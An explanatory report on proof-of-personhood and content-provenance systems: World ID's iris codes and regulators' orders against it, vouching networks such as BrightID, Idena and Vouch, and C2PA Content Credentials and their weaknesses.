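Suppose Maria wants a World ID.

1. World's app on her phone generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. She looks into an Orb, which photographs her face and, in infrared light, both irises. Its software checks that a live person is in front of it and not a picture or a screen.
3. The Orb finds the iris in each photograph, masks any part that an eyelid or eyelash hides, and unrolls the ring into a rectangle. Filters turn the texture of the rectangle into an iris code, a string of 12,800 ones and zeros for each eye.
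4. Software splits the codes into fragments and encrypts each fragment for a different outside organisation.
5. Those organisations jointly compare her codes with the codes of everyone enrolled before. None of them sees a whole code.
6. If nobody matches, they keep her fragments for future comparisons, and World adds her public key to its list of enrolled keys.
7. The Orb sends a signed, encrypted copy of her images and codes to her phone and deletes its own copy.

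When Maria joins a forum, her phone proves that its key is on the list without revealing which one. It also computes a separate tag for each service, as in the government schemes.

Two photographs of the same eye never give identical codes, so the comparison in step 5 measures how much two codes differ. For example, the short codes 101100 and 100101 differ in two of six places, or 33%. According to WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of part of World's 2023 white paper, two codes from the same eye usually differ in less than 30% of their bits. Codes from different eyes differ in about half, like two series of coin tosses. Because a person may tilt her head, the system tries 31 rotations of each code, and even at the closest rotation, codes from different eyes differ in about 45% of their bits. The system declares a match when the difference is below a threshold set between the typical values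 for same and different eyes.

### What World keeps

World used to hold iris codes in a central database, and people who enrolled could let the company store their images too. It has since stopped both. The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to empower users* reported the end of image storage, and The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to set 'new standard' in data protection* reported that the project had deleted its old codes after moving to secret sharing.

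Secret sharing splits a number into pieces that are meaningless on their own. To share the number 7 among three organisations, a computer might pick 4 and 9 at random and choose 4 as the last piece, because 4 + 9 + 4 = 17, which ends in 7. Each organisation sees only a random digit. If the organisations hold pieces of two secrets, each can add its own two pieces, and the three results are pieces of the two secrets' sum. Multiplying the secrets is harder and requires the organisations to exchange messages.

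*Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) rearranged the iris comparison so that it needs few messages. For a million stored codes, one such change cut the traffic from about 3 GB to 2 MB. With eight powerful graphics chips for each of three organisations, the system made 4.29 billion comparisons a second. Checking a newcomer against a database of 18 million people requires about 1.1 billion comparisons (18 million people × 2 eyes × 31 rotations), which would take roughly a quarter of a second at that speed.

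The design assumes that most of the three organisations are honest, because any two could pool their fragments and rebuild everyone's codes. It also assumes that each one runs the agreed program. In 2025 World introduced a version that reveals only whether there was a match, and no longer how close it was. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) names the software company Nethermind and universities in Germany, South Korea and California as participants. According to Biometric Update, neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the system, runs a node.

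Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026) says that the Orb holds a person's data only for the seconds it needs and that the company retains none. Jeff John Roberts reports in Fortune's newsletter *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026) that the system creates no central database of individuals. More accurately, a database exists in fragments, which reveal nothing unless enough of their holders combine them.

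### The chance of matching a stranger

World ID compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so the risk of wrongly rejecting someone grows with the database. If N people have enrolled and each comparison has a false-match rate f, the chance that a newcomer falsely matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>. When that chance is small, it is approximately N × f.

World's white paper gives f as 1 in 40 trillion. With 18 million people enrolled, a newcomer's chance of wrongful rejection is about 1 in 2.2 million, and the system has wrongly rejected about four people in total (N<sup>2</sup> × f ÷ 2). With a billion people enrolled, the newcomer's chance would be 1 in 40,000 and the total about 12,500.

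Scanning both eyes makes these numbers possible. The system could reject a newcomer if either eye matched a stranger's, or only if both did. The table applies both rules to single-eye error rates the white paper discusses. Requiring both eyes to match squares the single-eye rate if matches in a person's two eyes are independent.

| Single-eye false-match rate | Rule | Newcomer's risk, 18 million enrolled | Newcomer's risk, 1 billion enrolled |
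| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 in 10 million (a laboratory system) | Either eye | 98% | Almost certain |
| 1.1 in 10 million (a laboratory system) | Both eyes | 1 in 4.6 million | 1 in 83,000 |
| 1 in a million (World's cautious early estimate) | Both eyes | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The white paper concludes that the either-eye rule breaks down at a few million users, and that a system for billions has to require both eyes to match. But requiring both also makes it easier to enrol twice, because a cheat needs only one eye to go unrecognised. If each eye fails to match its own earlier photograph 0.014% of the time, as in the laboratory system, about 1 in 3,600 second attempts would succeed. At World's cautious estimate of 0.5% per eye, 1 in 100 would. These rates don't rise as the database grows, but they assume that the cheat does nothing to change how her eyes look.

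The figure of 1 in 40 trillion comes from a calculation. World gives a probability of 1.6 in 10 million that codes from two different eyes differ in less than 38% of their bits, and the square of that is about 1 in 40 trillion. Its published test used 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people and sorted every pair correctly. By a standard statistical rule, a test of that size with no errors can rule out error rates above roughly 1 in 800,000, but only if all the pairs are independent, which is impossible with 303 people. The white paper calls for larger and more diverse tests.

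Much larger tests exist for another iris code. In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, John Daugman of Cambridge University, who developed iris codes in the 1990s, reports that error rates in 1.2 trillion comparisons from American government tests closely followed his predictions. He also reports that a person's two eyes produce almost completely independent codes, which supports World's squaring. But the tests found a false match once in 25,000 comparisons at a threshold of 36%, a far worse rate than World gives for the looser threshold of 38%. World's code is longer and comes from sharper images, so it may well be better, but the government tests can't show by how much.

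Daugman also found that iris patterns vary less in some ethnic groups than in others. He calculated that a database using one eye and a strict threshold could hold about 134,000 people from the least varied group, or 1.02 million from the most varied, before two of them were likely to match falsely. One sample of West African irises fell near the lower end of that range. If the same is true of World's code, Africans would be wrongly rejected disproportionately often, and an average rate would hide the difference.

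### Who has enrolled, and for what

In July 2026 the World Foundation said that World ID had verified more than 18 million people, who had used it for more than 475 million proofs, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). That is an average of about 26 proofs per person. The total isn't broken down by service, so it is unclear how many proofs went to outside websites and how many stayed within World's own products.

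Downloading World's app does not show that a person is unique. When World launched in the United States in spring 2025, it reported about 26 million app users, of whom about 12 million had been verified at an Orb. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the app now handles three kinds of proof, and that only the one called Proof of Human requires an Orb. World also wants AI agents to carry evidence that a verified person is behind them.

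Most people who enrolled were also rewarded, and Fortune (2025) describes participants receiving a cryptocurrency called WLD in return for a scan. OpenID had a billion accounts but few sites that accepted them. World also started with few sites, but it could pay people to join. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination* reports that more than 350,000 people in Kenya enrolled within a week of the launch, for tokens worth about 7,000 shillings per person, then roughly $50. They made up a quarter of World's users at the time.

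The token filled the database quickly, but it makes enrolment a poor measure of demand for the credential, since people may sign up only for the money. Cryptography Engineering (2023) calls such giveaways standard practice for cryptocurrency projects, which hope that people will then use what they are given. World also sells the token, WLD, to investors to pay its costs. It raised $135 million that way in May 2025 and $52.5 million in July 2026, although WLD has lost about 95% of its peak value. The Foundation hopes eventually to cover its costs with fees from services that accept World ID.

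### Zoom calls and banks

On 18 October 2026 World made a check for video calls available to all of Zoom's enterprise customers, as part of a set of products for banks and other financial firms. The check, described in Torpey (2026), *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, compares the face picture that the Orb took, a new selfie and frames from the Zoom video. If all three match, everyone on the call sees a badge on the participant's picture. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. World offers to put an Orb in the client's office so staff can enrol there.

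World uses the deepfake fraud at Arup to advertise the product. With the check, the fake colleagues would have had no badge, but the employee would still have had to notice that it was missing. Bank customers mostly failed to notice when a website lacked its green company name. A firm can avoid that problem by requiring the check for sensitive calls, which Roberts says is possible.

The badge's long lifetime is a weakness because a criminal could pass the check with his own face and then switch to a false one, unless the software keeps checking the video. A World ID also contains no name, so the badge can confirm that someone is the finance chief only if the firm has linked the right Zoom account to the right person.

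There is little independent evidence of use. Torpey notes that World named no bank as a customer at the launch, and that its partners were still exploring the technology. World listed five initial partners, including Bain Capital and Pantera Capital. Bain's cryptocurrency arm and Pantera have both bought WLD tokens, so they stand to gain if World looks successful. Stronger evidence would be firms with no stake in the token paying for the service and renewing. World also announced a deal in April with the dating app Tinder, and dating sites have their own reason to limit each person to one profile.

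### Buying a second World ID

Anyone who wants a thousand World IDs can try to buy them from people who enrolled honestly. In May 2023, before the public launch, cryptocurrency news sites reported that traders in China were selling World IDs for $30 or less, and that people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya had enrolled for them. Tools for Humanity acknowledged that buyers had paid people to enrol and had the credentials delivered to the buyers' apps.

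At $30 each, a thousand World IDs would cost $30,000, compared with about $80 for the text-message codes that open a thousand Facebook accounts. The scan makes false accounts several hundred times more expensive, which would make spam unprofitable for most spammers but would not deter someone who wanted to swing a vote over a large sum of money.

Some people enrolled without really knowing what they had agreed to. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the High Court of Kenya found that Orb operators had often installed the app and accepted the terms for users. People who enrolled that way had little reason to value the credential when someone offered them cash for it.

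World's main countermeasure is Face Auth, which it first piloted in September 2024. The phone compares a new selfie with the signed picture from the Orb, so a buyer with a different face fails the check. This works only if the service asks for the check, and a seller can still take a selfie whenever the buyer needs one. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a draft World design that would move the comparison from the phone to a protected computer in the cloud. That would make cheating on the phone harder, but the face images would have to leave the device.

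Someone who sells her World ID for $30 can't enrol again, because her irises are already on file, and she may later need one to use a service. World could let her replace the credential at an Orb. That would also make purchases riskier for buyers, because any seller could later cancel the sale. But a replacement with a new secret would also let banned spammers return, as it would in the government schemes.

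### A leaked iris

Estonia gave its cardholders new keys after the 2017 flaw, and a website can replace a stolen key within minutes, but Maria can't replace her irises. If enough organisations combined their fragments, or an intruder broke into several of them, they could rebuild iris codes that would match her eyes for life. Anyone with a good infrared photograph of her eyes could then compute a code and find out whether she had enrolled.

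A leak of iris codes would do less direct damage than copied fingerprints did in India, because World uses the iris only to check for duplicates at enrolment. Later proofs depend on the key in Maria's phone, so a thief with her iris code couldn't sign in as her. The danger is tracking, and it would grow if other organisations started collecting iris scans.

### Why regulators stepped in

Data protection authorities in many countries have ordered World to stop or change its work. Torpey lists several of these orders, and the table adds Brazil's.

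| Place and date | Order | Main ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spain, March 2024 | Stop collecting data for three months | Complaints about poor information, children's data and people's inability to withdraw consent |
| Hong Kong, May 2024 | Stop scanning | Collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" |
| Brazil, January 2025 | Stop paying people for scans | Payment could interfere with free consent |
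| Indonesia, May 2025 | Suspend the service | A local operator lacked its own registration and used another company's |
| Kenya, May 2025 | Delete the data, and stop collecting more without a proper assessment | No registration, no valid impact assessment, and consent induced by tokens |
| Philippines, October 2025 | Cease and desist | Tokens amounted to "undue influence" on consent |

The Kenyan judgment is the most detailed. In June 2022 the data protection commissioner told the project to restrict its processing, and the companies replied that they would continue. The companies had scanned people's faces and irises without first registering, and had offered them tokens with vague explanations. The judge ruled that people who agreed under these conditions had not given free, specific or informed consent. Katiba Institute, the Kenyan organisation that brought the case, later welcomed the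 deletion of the data.

World has answered regulators mainly by changing its technology. AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026), a formal warning from the Spanish data protection agency, includes a letter in which Tools for Humanity announced its return to Spain. The company cited the publication of the Orb's hardware designs, the copy that users keep on their phones, and the new fragment system, which it said verifies people without transferring or storing sensitive personal data. It also promised to test rewards such as digital subscriptions instead of tokens.

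The agency was not convinced. It reasoned that an iris code may well meet the legal definition of biometric data, however the company stores it, because the code serves to establish that a person is unique and has not registered before. It added that "your device" seemed in practice to mean the company's own app, over which the company keeps some control. The company's impact assessments had not settled whether a less intrusive method would work as well. The agency warned that the plans might break the law but did not find a violation. World postponed its Spanish relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

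The redesign removes the most obvious danger, a single server full of iris codes. It is less clear whether the remaining data are anonymous. No single organisation can read Maria's code, and none needs her name, but the system must hold something specific to her to recognise her eyes if she comes back in ten years.

The fragments also don't address the objection to payment, which mattered to the authorities in Brazil, Kenya and the Philippines. A free subscription puts less pressure on people than cash, but it still rewards them for a scan. The company would learn more about real demand if it offered nothing.

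### What outsiders can check

World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable". The company, Tools for Humanity, makes the narrower claim that much of the Orb is open source. Outsiders can check the published code for mistakes, but they can't easily tell whether a particular Orb runs it. The security firm Least Authority audited the secret-sharing system before the 2025 redesign, but a code review can't show what the operators' machines do every day.

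Wang and colleagues examined which steps of enrolment an outsider can verify under the published design. They describe two ways a person could get a second credential even if the duplicate check works correctly. She could submit her real iris code for the comparison but have a blank one stored, so the system would not recognise her the next time. Or she could start two enrolments at once, and both would pass because neither was in the database yet. According to World's documents, the stored fragments are the same ones the organisations compared, which should prevent the blank-code trick if the operators follow the design. But the sources Wang and colleagues inspected did not establish that anyone else could verify this, or that the database had not changed between the check and the credential. They analysed documents and did not test the live system.

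Their alternative would let outsiders check these steps, although they have not yet connected all its parts. It still requires trust in the machine that captures a person's features. According to WorldDAO, World's white paper likewise describes the Orb as "the only trusted component in the system". An attacker who could sign as an Orb could register fake people without scanning anyone, by generating random strings of 12,800 bits. Each string would differ from every real code in about half its bits, so the system would accept it as a new person.

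Website owners can find false certificates in the public logs, but a credential issued to an invented person has no real owner to look for it. Outsiders could count World's enrolled keys and compare the total with its claims, but couldn't tell which keys belonged to invented people.

An independent group could test how often the system misses ordinary duplicates by sending 1,000 volunteers to enrol twice. If the system caught all 1,000 repeat attempts, its miss rate would probably be below 0.3%. Regulators could also buy World IDs on the black market to learn the current price, as researchers already do for text-message codes. Neither test would detect IDs issued to invented people. Finding those would require inspecting the Orbs and their signing keys.

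An issuer's headline count can be much larger than the number of IDs it has verified. The founder of Humanity Protocol, a competitor that scans palms, admitted that the company had verified only about one in nine of its Human IDs, and this became public only because someone recorded him.

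## Vouching networks that try to count unique people

World ID depends on a device that outsiders can't fully inspect. Several other systems avoid scanners and central issuers by asking people to vouch for each other, as PGP users did. But vouching for a unique person is harder than vouching for a key. When Ana signs Ben's PGP key, she needs to know only that the key is his. To vouch that he is a unique person, she also has to know that he has no second account, and she can't see what he does elsewhere. If his colleagues vouch for one account and his football team for another, Ben counts twice even though nobody lied.

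A second PGP key did no harm because nobody received anything per key. Systems that count people usually do so to share votes or money equally, so a second account gives its owner a second share.

### One person, one place

A pseudonym party works because nobody can be in two places at once. People meet at a set time, scan each other's QR codes and leave with anonymous credentials. Suppose three towns hold parties on the same Saturday, close the doors at noon and scan each person once on the way out. Ben can attend only one, so he gets one credential without giving his name. If one town held its party at four o'clock instead, he could take a train there and collect a second.

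"Proof-of-Personhood", a 2017 paper by Maria Borge, Bryan Ford and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, proposed using such credentials to run a cryptocurrency meant to give each person equal influence. In Bitcoin, influence grows with computing power, and in many other cryptocurrencies it grows with the money a participant locks up. EPFL (2018) describes the aim as an online society whose members are real people but remain "anonymous but accountable".

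Participants have to keep attending parties because their credentials expire. This is hard for people who live far from one. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) suggests using gatherings that people already attend, such as conferences and civic ceremonies. A dishonest organiser could also scan codes for people who weren't there. Anyone in the room could catch this by counting heads and comparing the total with the published list. Outsiders can't check World's Orbs this way. But the head count wouldn't help if only the organiser's friends attended.

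### BrightID's map of acquaintances

BrightID tries to identify unique people using a map of who knows whom. Users build the map by connecting with people they know, and software scores each account by its position relative to a few trusted accounts, called seeds. An attacker can create ten thousand accounts and connect them to each other without anyone's help, but must persuade or trick a real person to get each connection to the rest of the map.

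BrightID adapted a method called SybilRank, which works roughly as follows. In each round, every account divides its points equally among its connections. Suppose Ana is the seed, with 100 points and four connections, so each connection gets 25. One of them, Elif, has five connections, including a fake account that she accepted by mistake, and she passes 5 points to each. Only those 5 points have reached the attacker, and he has to spread them across all his accounts, whether he has ten or ten thousand.

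This makes mass-produced accounts easy to spot, but it doesn't catch Ben, whose two accounts both have real friends. It also gives low scores to people with few connections near a seed. Siddarth and colleagues found that in 2020 BrightID had no established way for people without ties to its network to join, and that nobody had shown its scoring could withstand several kinds of attack. Each service can choose its own seeds, so an account might count as a person on one site but not on another. DiResta says such systems protect privacy better than documents or biometrics. She thinks they may work in bounded communities but become difficult at scale, and may exclude newcomers, dissidents and isolated people.

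### A reward for finding duplicates

Proof of Humanity, which the online dispute-resolution project Kleros developed, pays people to look for second accounts.

1. An applicant posts a video of herself and pays a deposit.
2. Someone whom the system has already verified vouches for her.
3. For several days, any verified member can challenge the application.
4. If the online court agrees that she broke the rules, the challenger receives the deposit. Otherwise, she gets it back and joins.

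Under the 2020 plan, members who vouched for a duplicate would also lose their own place and the money they had put up. The reward gives people a reason to look for duplicates, which are otherwise easy to miss. Cloudflare similarly overlooked false certificates for its own address that were listed in public logs for a year and a half.

Applicants lose privacy because each has to publish a video of her face. Comparing the videos also reveals duplicate accounts only if the faces are real. Software can now produce a different face for each account, so a challenger would find no match.

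An earlier project, Humanity DAO, shows what can happen when nobody is in charge. From May 2019, its members voted on applicants' social media profiles and approved about 640 people. Attackers then changed its rules to make joining prohibitively expensive. Its creators had given themselves very little power to reverse such changes, and the project ended in January 2020.

### Idena's simultaneous tests

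Idena, a cryptocurrency network that launched in August 2019, moved the pseudonym party online. Newcomers needed an invitation from a member. Every one to three weeks, participants around the world logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed the same pictures in two different orders, and only one order made sense as a story. Participants made the puzzles, because computer-generated puzzles are easier for programs to solve. Siddarth and colleagues reported in 2020 that people solved about 95% of the puzzles and AI teams solved 60–76%. Today's models would probably do much better.

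Participants who kept missing the tests lost their accounts. Those who passed earned Idena's tokens, and the system locked up a fifth of what each account earned. Anyone with the private key could withdraw the locked tokens, which closed the account. A seller could therefore take a buyer's money and then close the account. Few people wanted to take that risk, which discouraged the kind of account sales that World ID has suffered.

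### What the operators did

In *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found that operators on Idena paid people to take the tests and controlled their accounts. They studied Idena from its launch until May 2022, using public transaction records, the community's chat channels and private messages from operators. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman own its tokens, so they had some reason to play down its problems, which makes their unflattering findings easier to believe.

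The first sign of pooling on Idena was that many accounts sent their earnings to the same address at the same moment, and the money then went to currency exchanges. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take the tests for local currency as part of his "human pool". Modified versions of Idena's software hid the private key from the person solving the puzzles.

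In March 2021 Idena let accounts join pools openly, each under one operator. It hoped to make pooling visible and to let operators handle technical chores without needing members' keys. But the change also made pools cheaper to run, because one computer could now serve all of a pool's accounts. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts outside pools fell from 62% to 27%.

The researchers examined all 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. In each one, accounts issued the same instructions at the same time or one after another, a strong sign that one person held all the keys. Payments between pools showed that some had the same operator, which left 23 separate operations. The table shows the situation in May 2022.

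| | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 23 operations | About 40% | About 48% |
| The largest three of these | About 19% | About 24% |
| People outside any pool | 27% | 18% |

The true share may be higher, because the researchers didn't examine 84 smaller pools that held another 21.5% of accounts.

The transactions show who controlled the keys but not what the account holders understood. Some may have happily paid an operator to save themselves trouble. The researchers think most did not, partly because they found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints from dissatisfied customers. Two operators, with about 14% of all accounts, admitted paying people to take the tests, and another, in Egypt, posted a video of children taking them. One Indonesian operator was collecting rewards for more than 1,400 people.

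None of this required anyone to forge a signature or break a key, and a real person solved the puzzles. Passing the test showed that a human was present for those two minutes, but later signatures showed only that somebody had the private key. Idena couldn't check that this was the same person. It added warnings to the test page, but they rarely had any effect.

### When it pays to rent an identity

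An operator profits from an account if its reward exceeds the person's pay plus the cost of coordination. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that an account earned roughly $2 to $14 per round of tests, for about half an hour of work. The median hourly wage was about $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia.

Suppose an operator pays each person $1.20 per round, which is more than the median half-hour wage in either country. The operator also spends $0.30 per account on reminders and payments, and $100 per round on computers and staff.

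| Reward per account | Left after $1.50 of costs | Profit with 50 accounts | Profit with 500 accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $14 | $12.50 | $525 | $6,150 |
| $2 | $0.50 | A loss of $75 | $150 |

When the reward is $14, the operator breaks even with eight accounts, but at $2 he needs 200. Small operators therefore leave first when rewards fall, which may help explain why three operations came to control so much of Idena.

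Cutting the reward below $1.50 would make renting accounts unprofitable, but it would also remove the main reason for honest people to turn up every few weeks. Somebody who wants votes might still rent accounts at a loss.

A participant who understood the system could have kept the whole $14. The operator's margin depends on the participant not knowing this, or being unable to keep a computer running and exchange the tokens for local money, and better puzzles would not change that.

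Idena survived because its voting rule gave each pool only one vote, which left the 27% of accounts outside the pools with about 89% of the votes. In May 2022 those accounts voted to make rewards depend partly on how many tokens an account had locked up. Two of the three largest operations closed after this and later rule changes. But wealth now affected what a person earned, which Idena had set out to avoid.

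### Vouch

Open-source software projects, which let anyone propose changes to their code, have recently turned to vouching for a different reason. AI can now write a plausible change in minutes, but a maintainer still has to read it. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for proposals that maintainers had labelled as AI "slop". They found 1,786 in 76 projects, with a monthly peak of 342 in May 2026. The real number is probably higher, since many maintainers don't use such labels. Maintainers had accepted fewer than 1% of the labelled proposals, compared with about 85% of proposals in a large study from before AI coding tools.

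In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, the programmer behind the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch. He argued that the effort of writing code used to keep out most poor contributions, and that AI had removed that barrier.

A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file of usernames. A maintainer adds someone by writing "vouch" in a discussion, or blocks them by writing "denounce", optionally with a reason. When someone who isn't on the list proposes a change, the software can close the proposal automatically. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, newcomers to Hashimoto's own projects need only introduce themselves and describe how they would like to help. People on the list can't vouch for others, though a later version lets a project name additional people who can.

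Projects can also read each other's lists. Hashimoto, writing as mitchellh in *Vouch*, hopes the lists will form a web of trust, so that a contributor who has proved trustworthy in one project can start work in another.

Vouch doesn't count unique people or prove that a contributor is human. Its lists contain usernames, and one person can have several. Someone a project has denounced can open a new account and introduce himself again, but he can't submit a hundred proposals before a maintainer has heard of him.

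Interest in Vouch was immediate, with the software index Ecosyste.ms recording 3,024 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) within eleven days of the project's creation. Actual use is harder to establish. A user of the web publishing system Plone recommended Vouch to that community in *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*. But rosslazer, who was building an index from public Vouch lists in February, said in *Show HN* that there was "so little adoption" that he had used the simplest possible scoring. Raskin and colleagues, writing in November, still gave Ghostty as their example.

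GitHub has added built-in controls that may reduce demand for Vouch. Since February, projects have been able to turn off outside proposals or accept them only from chosen collaborators. Since June, they have also been able to limit how many proposals each outsider can have open.

### Does it shut out newcomers?

Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, worry that maintainers may vouch for contributors who resemble them, since people tend to form ties with others like themselves. The next generation of maintainers will then come from that group. Outsiders also can no longer get a feature they need by writing it themselves and offering it to the project. The damage might not show for years, until the current maintainers leave.

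Hashimoto's reply is that each project sets its own rule. "I'm not the value police for the world," he wrote in his announcement, quoted in Willison's *Vouch* (2026). Projects' rules do differ. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied 67 open-source projects and communities with rules on AI contributions. Fourteen mainly aimed to keep AI-generated work out, 40 accepted it under conditions such as disclosure, and 13 relied on their ordinary quality standards.

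The reply is convincing for a project that admits anyone who writes a short introduction, because that is a low barrier and the realistic alternative may be worse for newcomers. The web browser project Ladybird, for example, no longer accepts public code proposals. Robles and German don't recommend removing the gates either, since projects would again have to review everything. They want projects to train successors deliberately.

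The reply is weaker for shared lists. If twenty projects copy one maintainer's decision to denounce someone, he can't easily avoid it by going elsewhere, and Vouch lets each project decide whether to hear appeals. Maintainers can also be wrong about who used AI. Raskin and colleagues found 117 proposals that maintainers had rejected or labelled with no explanation beyond the work looking AI-generated. Shared approvals, by contrast, can let in people who shouldn't be trusted. A commenter on rosslazer's index pointed out that somebody could create fake projects to vouch for himself, which is a form of the Sybil attack.

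### Where vouching holds up

Vouching works best among people who share work. Debian's developers and Ghostty's maintainers can judge newcomers by their contributions, and a maintainer who vouches for the wrong person may have to clean up after them. A second account brings little advantage, because its owner's code still has to be accepted. Idena's participants were mostly strangers to each other, and every additional account earned money.

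Many uses of proof of personhood are closer to Idena's situation. A petition or an online vote involves people who will never work together, and someone may gain from each extra signature or vote. An organiser could ask local clubs to vouch for their own members, but would still have to find people who belong to more than one club.

Shared work doesn't protect a group against a patient attacker, either. Whoever hid malicious code in the XZ utility first spent two years earning trust, so a vouching rule would probably have accepted them.

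## Content Credentials: signed records of where a photo or file came from

Content Credentials attach a credential to a file, rather than to a person or an account as World ID and Vouch do. The record can show which camera took a photo, which programs edited it and whether AI generated any of it. Six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began developing the standard in 2021 through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Google, Meta and OpenAI later joined its steering committee. TikTok announced in July 2026 that it would join too, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

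### From the camera to the reader

Suppose Maria photographs a flooded street outside her pharmacy with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera writes a manifest, which is a list of claims about the picture, such as the camera model, the time, and the fact that the image came from a sensor.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds it to the manifest, which ties the list to this one file.
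3. It signs the manifest with its private key and attaches a certificate for the matching public key. Websites use the same kind of certificate.
4. The local newspaper crops and brightens the picture in Photoshop. Photoshop writes a second manifest with a list of the edits and a hash of the new picture, puts the first manifest inside it, and signs the result with another key.
5. A reader opens the picture in a viewer, such as the free checking page of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that Adobe founded. The viewer recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks for the certificates' issuers on a list of trusted ones, much as a browser does with certificate authorities. If everything matches, it displays the history.

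A toy version of the hash multiplies each pixel's brightness by its position, adds the results, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. For a picture of four pixels with brightness 12, 200, 45 and 90, the sum is 907 and the hash is 34. If someone raises the third pixel to 46, the hash becomes 37 and the viewer reports a mismatch. A forger could easily find other pixels that also give 34, but nobody knows how to do that with a real hash.

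The hash has to skip part of the file, because the manifest sits inside the file and can't contain a hash of itself. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that viewers can't detect changes in the skipped part. If a program also leaves ordinary metadata such as a caption or location out of the hash, somebody could change that metadata and the viewer would still report a match.

Cropping also means that the hash in Maria's first manifest no longer matches the picture the reader sees, so the reader has to trust that Photoshop started from Maria's photo and recorded every edit. Apple (2026), which has built a competing system, objects that a compromise anywhere in the editing chain can make the record unreliable without the viewer noticing.

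### Where the record disappears

The newspaper then posts the picture on a social network, which makes smaller copies that load quickly on phones. Each copy is a new file that doesn't match the old hash. The network could sign a manifest that records the resizing, as Photoshop did, but networks have usually discarded the existing record instead. Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in which even saving a file could remove the record. A video kept its record if the user clicked the download button but lost it if the user right-clicked and chose "Save as".

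In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a Sora video, confirmed that its record identified it as AI-generated, and posted it on eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to open, and that description did not mention AI.

The news site Indicator ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. In a second audit in spring 2026, described in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the test files, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and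 was the only platform that had not improved.

These audits covered the easy case, in which a well-known company had made the file and could have marked it. Some failures happened before the upload. Meta, for example, did not seem to attach records to images from its own meta.ai service, although it helps run the standard.

Camera and software makers have adopted the standard more readily than the sites that display the files. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its photos, and Nikon added signing to its Z6III in August 2025. Google's Pixel Camera app signs pictures on phones, and Adobe's editing programs record changes. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and TikTok attached records to output from their AI tools, and Indicator found that Google had become more consistent about doing so by 2026.

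As with OpenID, companies have more reason to issue credentials than to accept them. An AI company can easily attach a record to a file and mention it when regulators ask about deepfakes. A platform has to design a label, answer complaints about it and perhaps reveal how much of its feed is synthetic, and few users will leave if it does nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

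YouTube has gone further than most platforms in using these records. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) describes the "Captured with a camera" notice that YouTube introduced that year for videos with a suitable record. In 2026 YouTube began to automatically label videos that make significant use of AI. According to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*, creators can dispute a mistaken label unless C2PA data confirms that AI generated the whole video. Forged records matter more when platforms rely on them in this way.

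### Stolen keys and a fooled camera

Camera makers were selling systems to prove that photos were genuine long before C2PA. In late 2010 ElcomSoft, a Russian software company, extracted the secret keys from Canon's EOS cameras and used them to add authentication data to manipulated pictures. Canon's verification kit accepted the fakes as original. In April 2011 the company did the same to Nikon. Katalov (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System*, explained that the cameras handled the signing key so badly that his team could copy it, and Nikon's software would then approve any picture they signed.

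Schneier (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, recalled co-writing a paper on this problem fifteen years earlier that proposed a hash chain to limit the harm from a stolen key. Each record in a hash chain contains a hash of the one before it. A thief who steals today's key can't insert a picture into last month's sequence, as long as someone else already has a later record.

The Nikon Z6III's image signing was compromised without anyone stealing a key. The camera has a mode that lays a new exposure over a picture already on the memory card, and it would accept a raw file from any Z6III. According to Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service*, a photographer known as Horshack exploited this.

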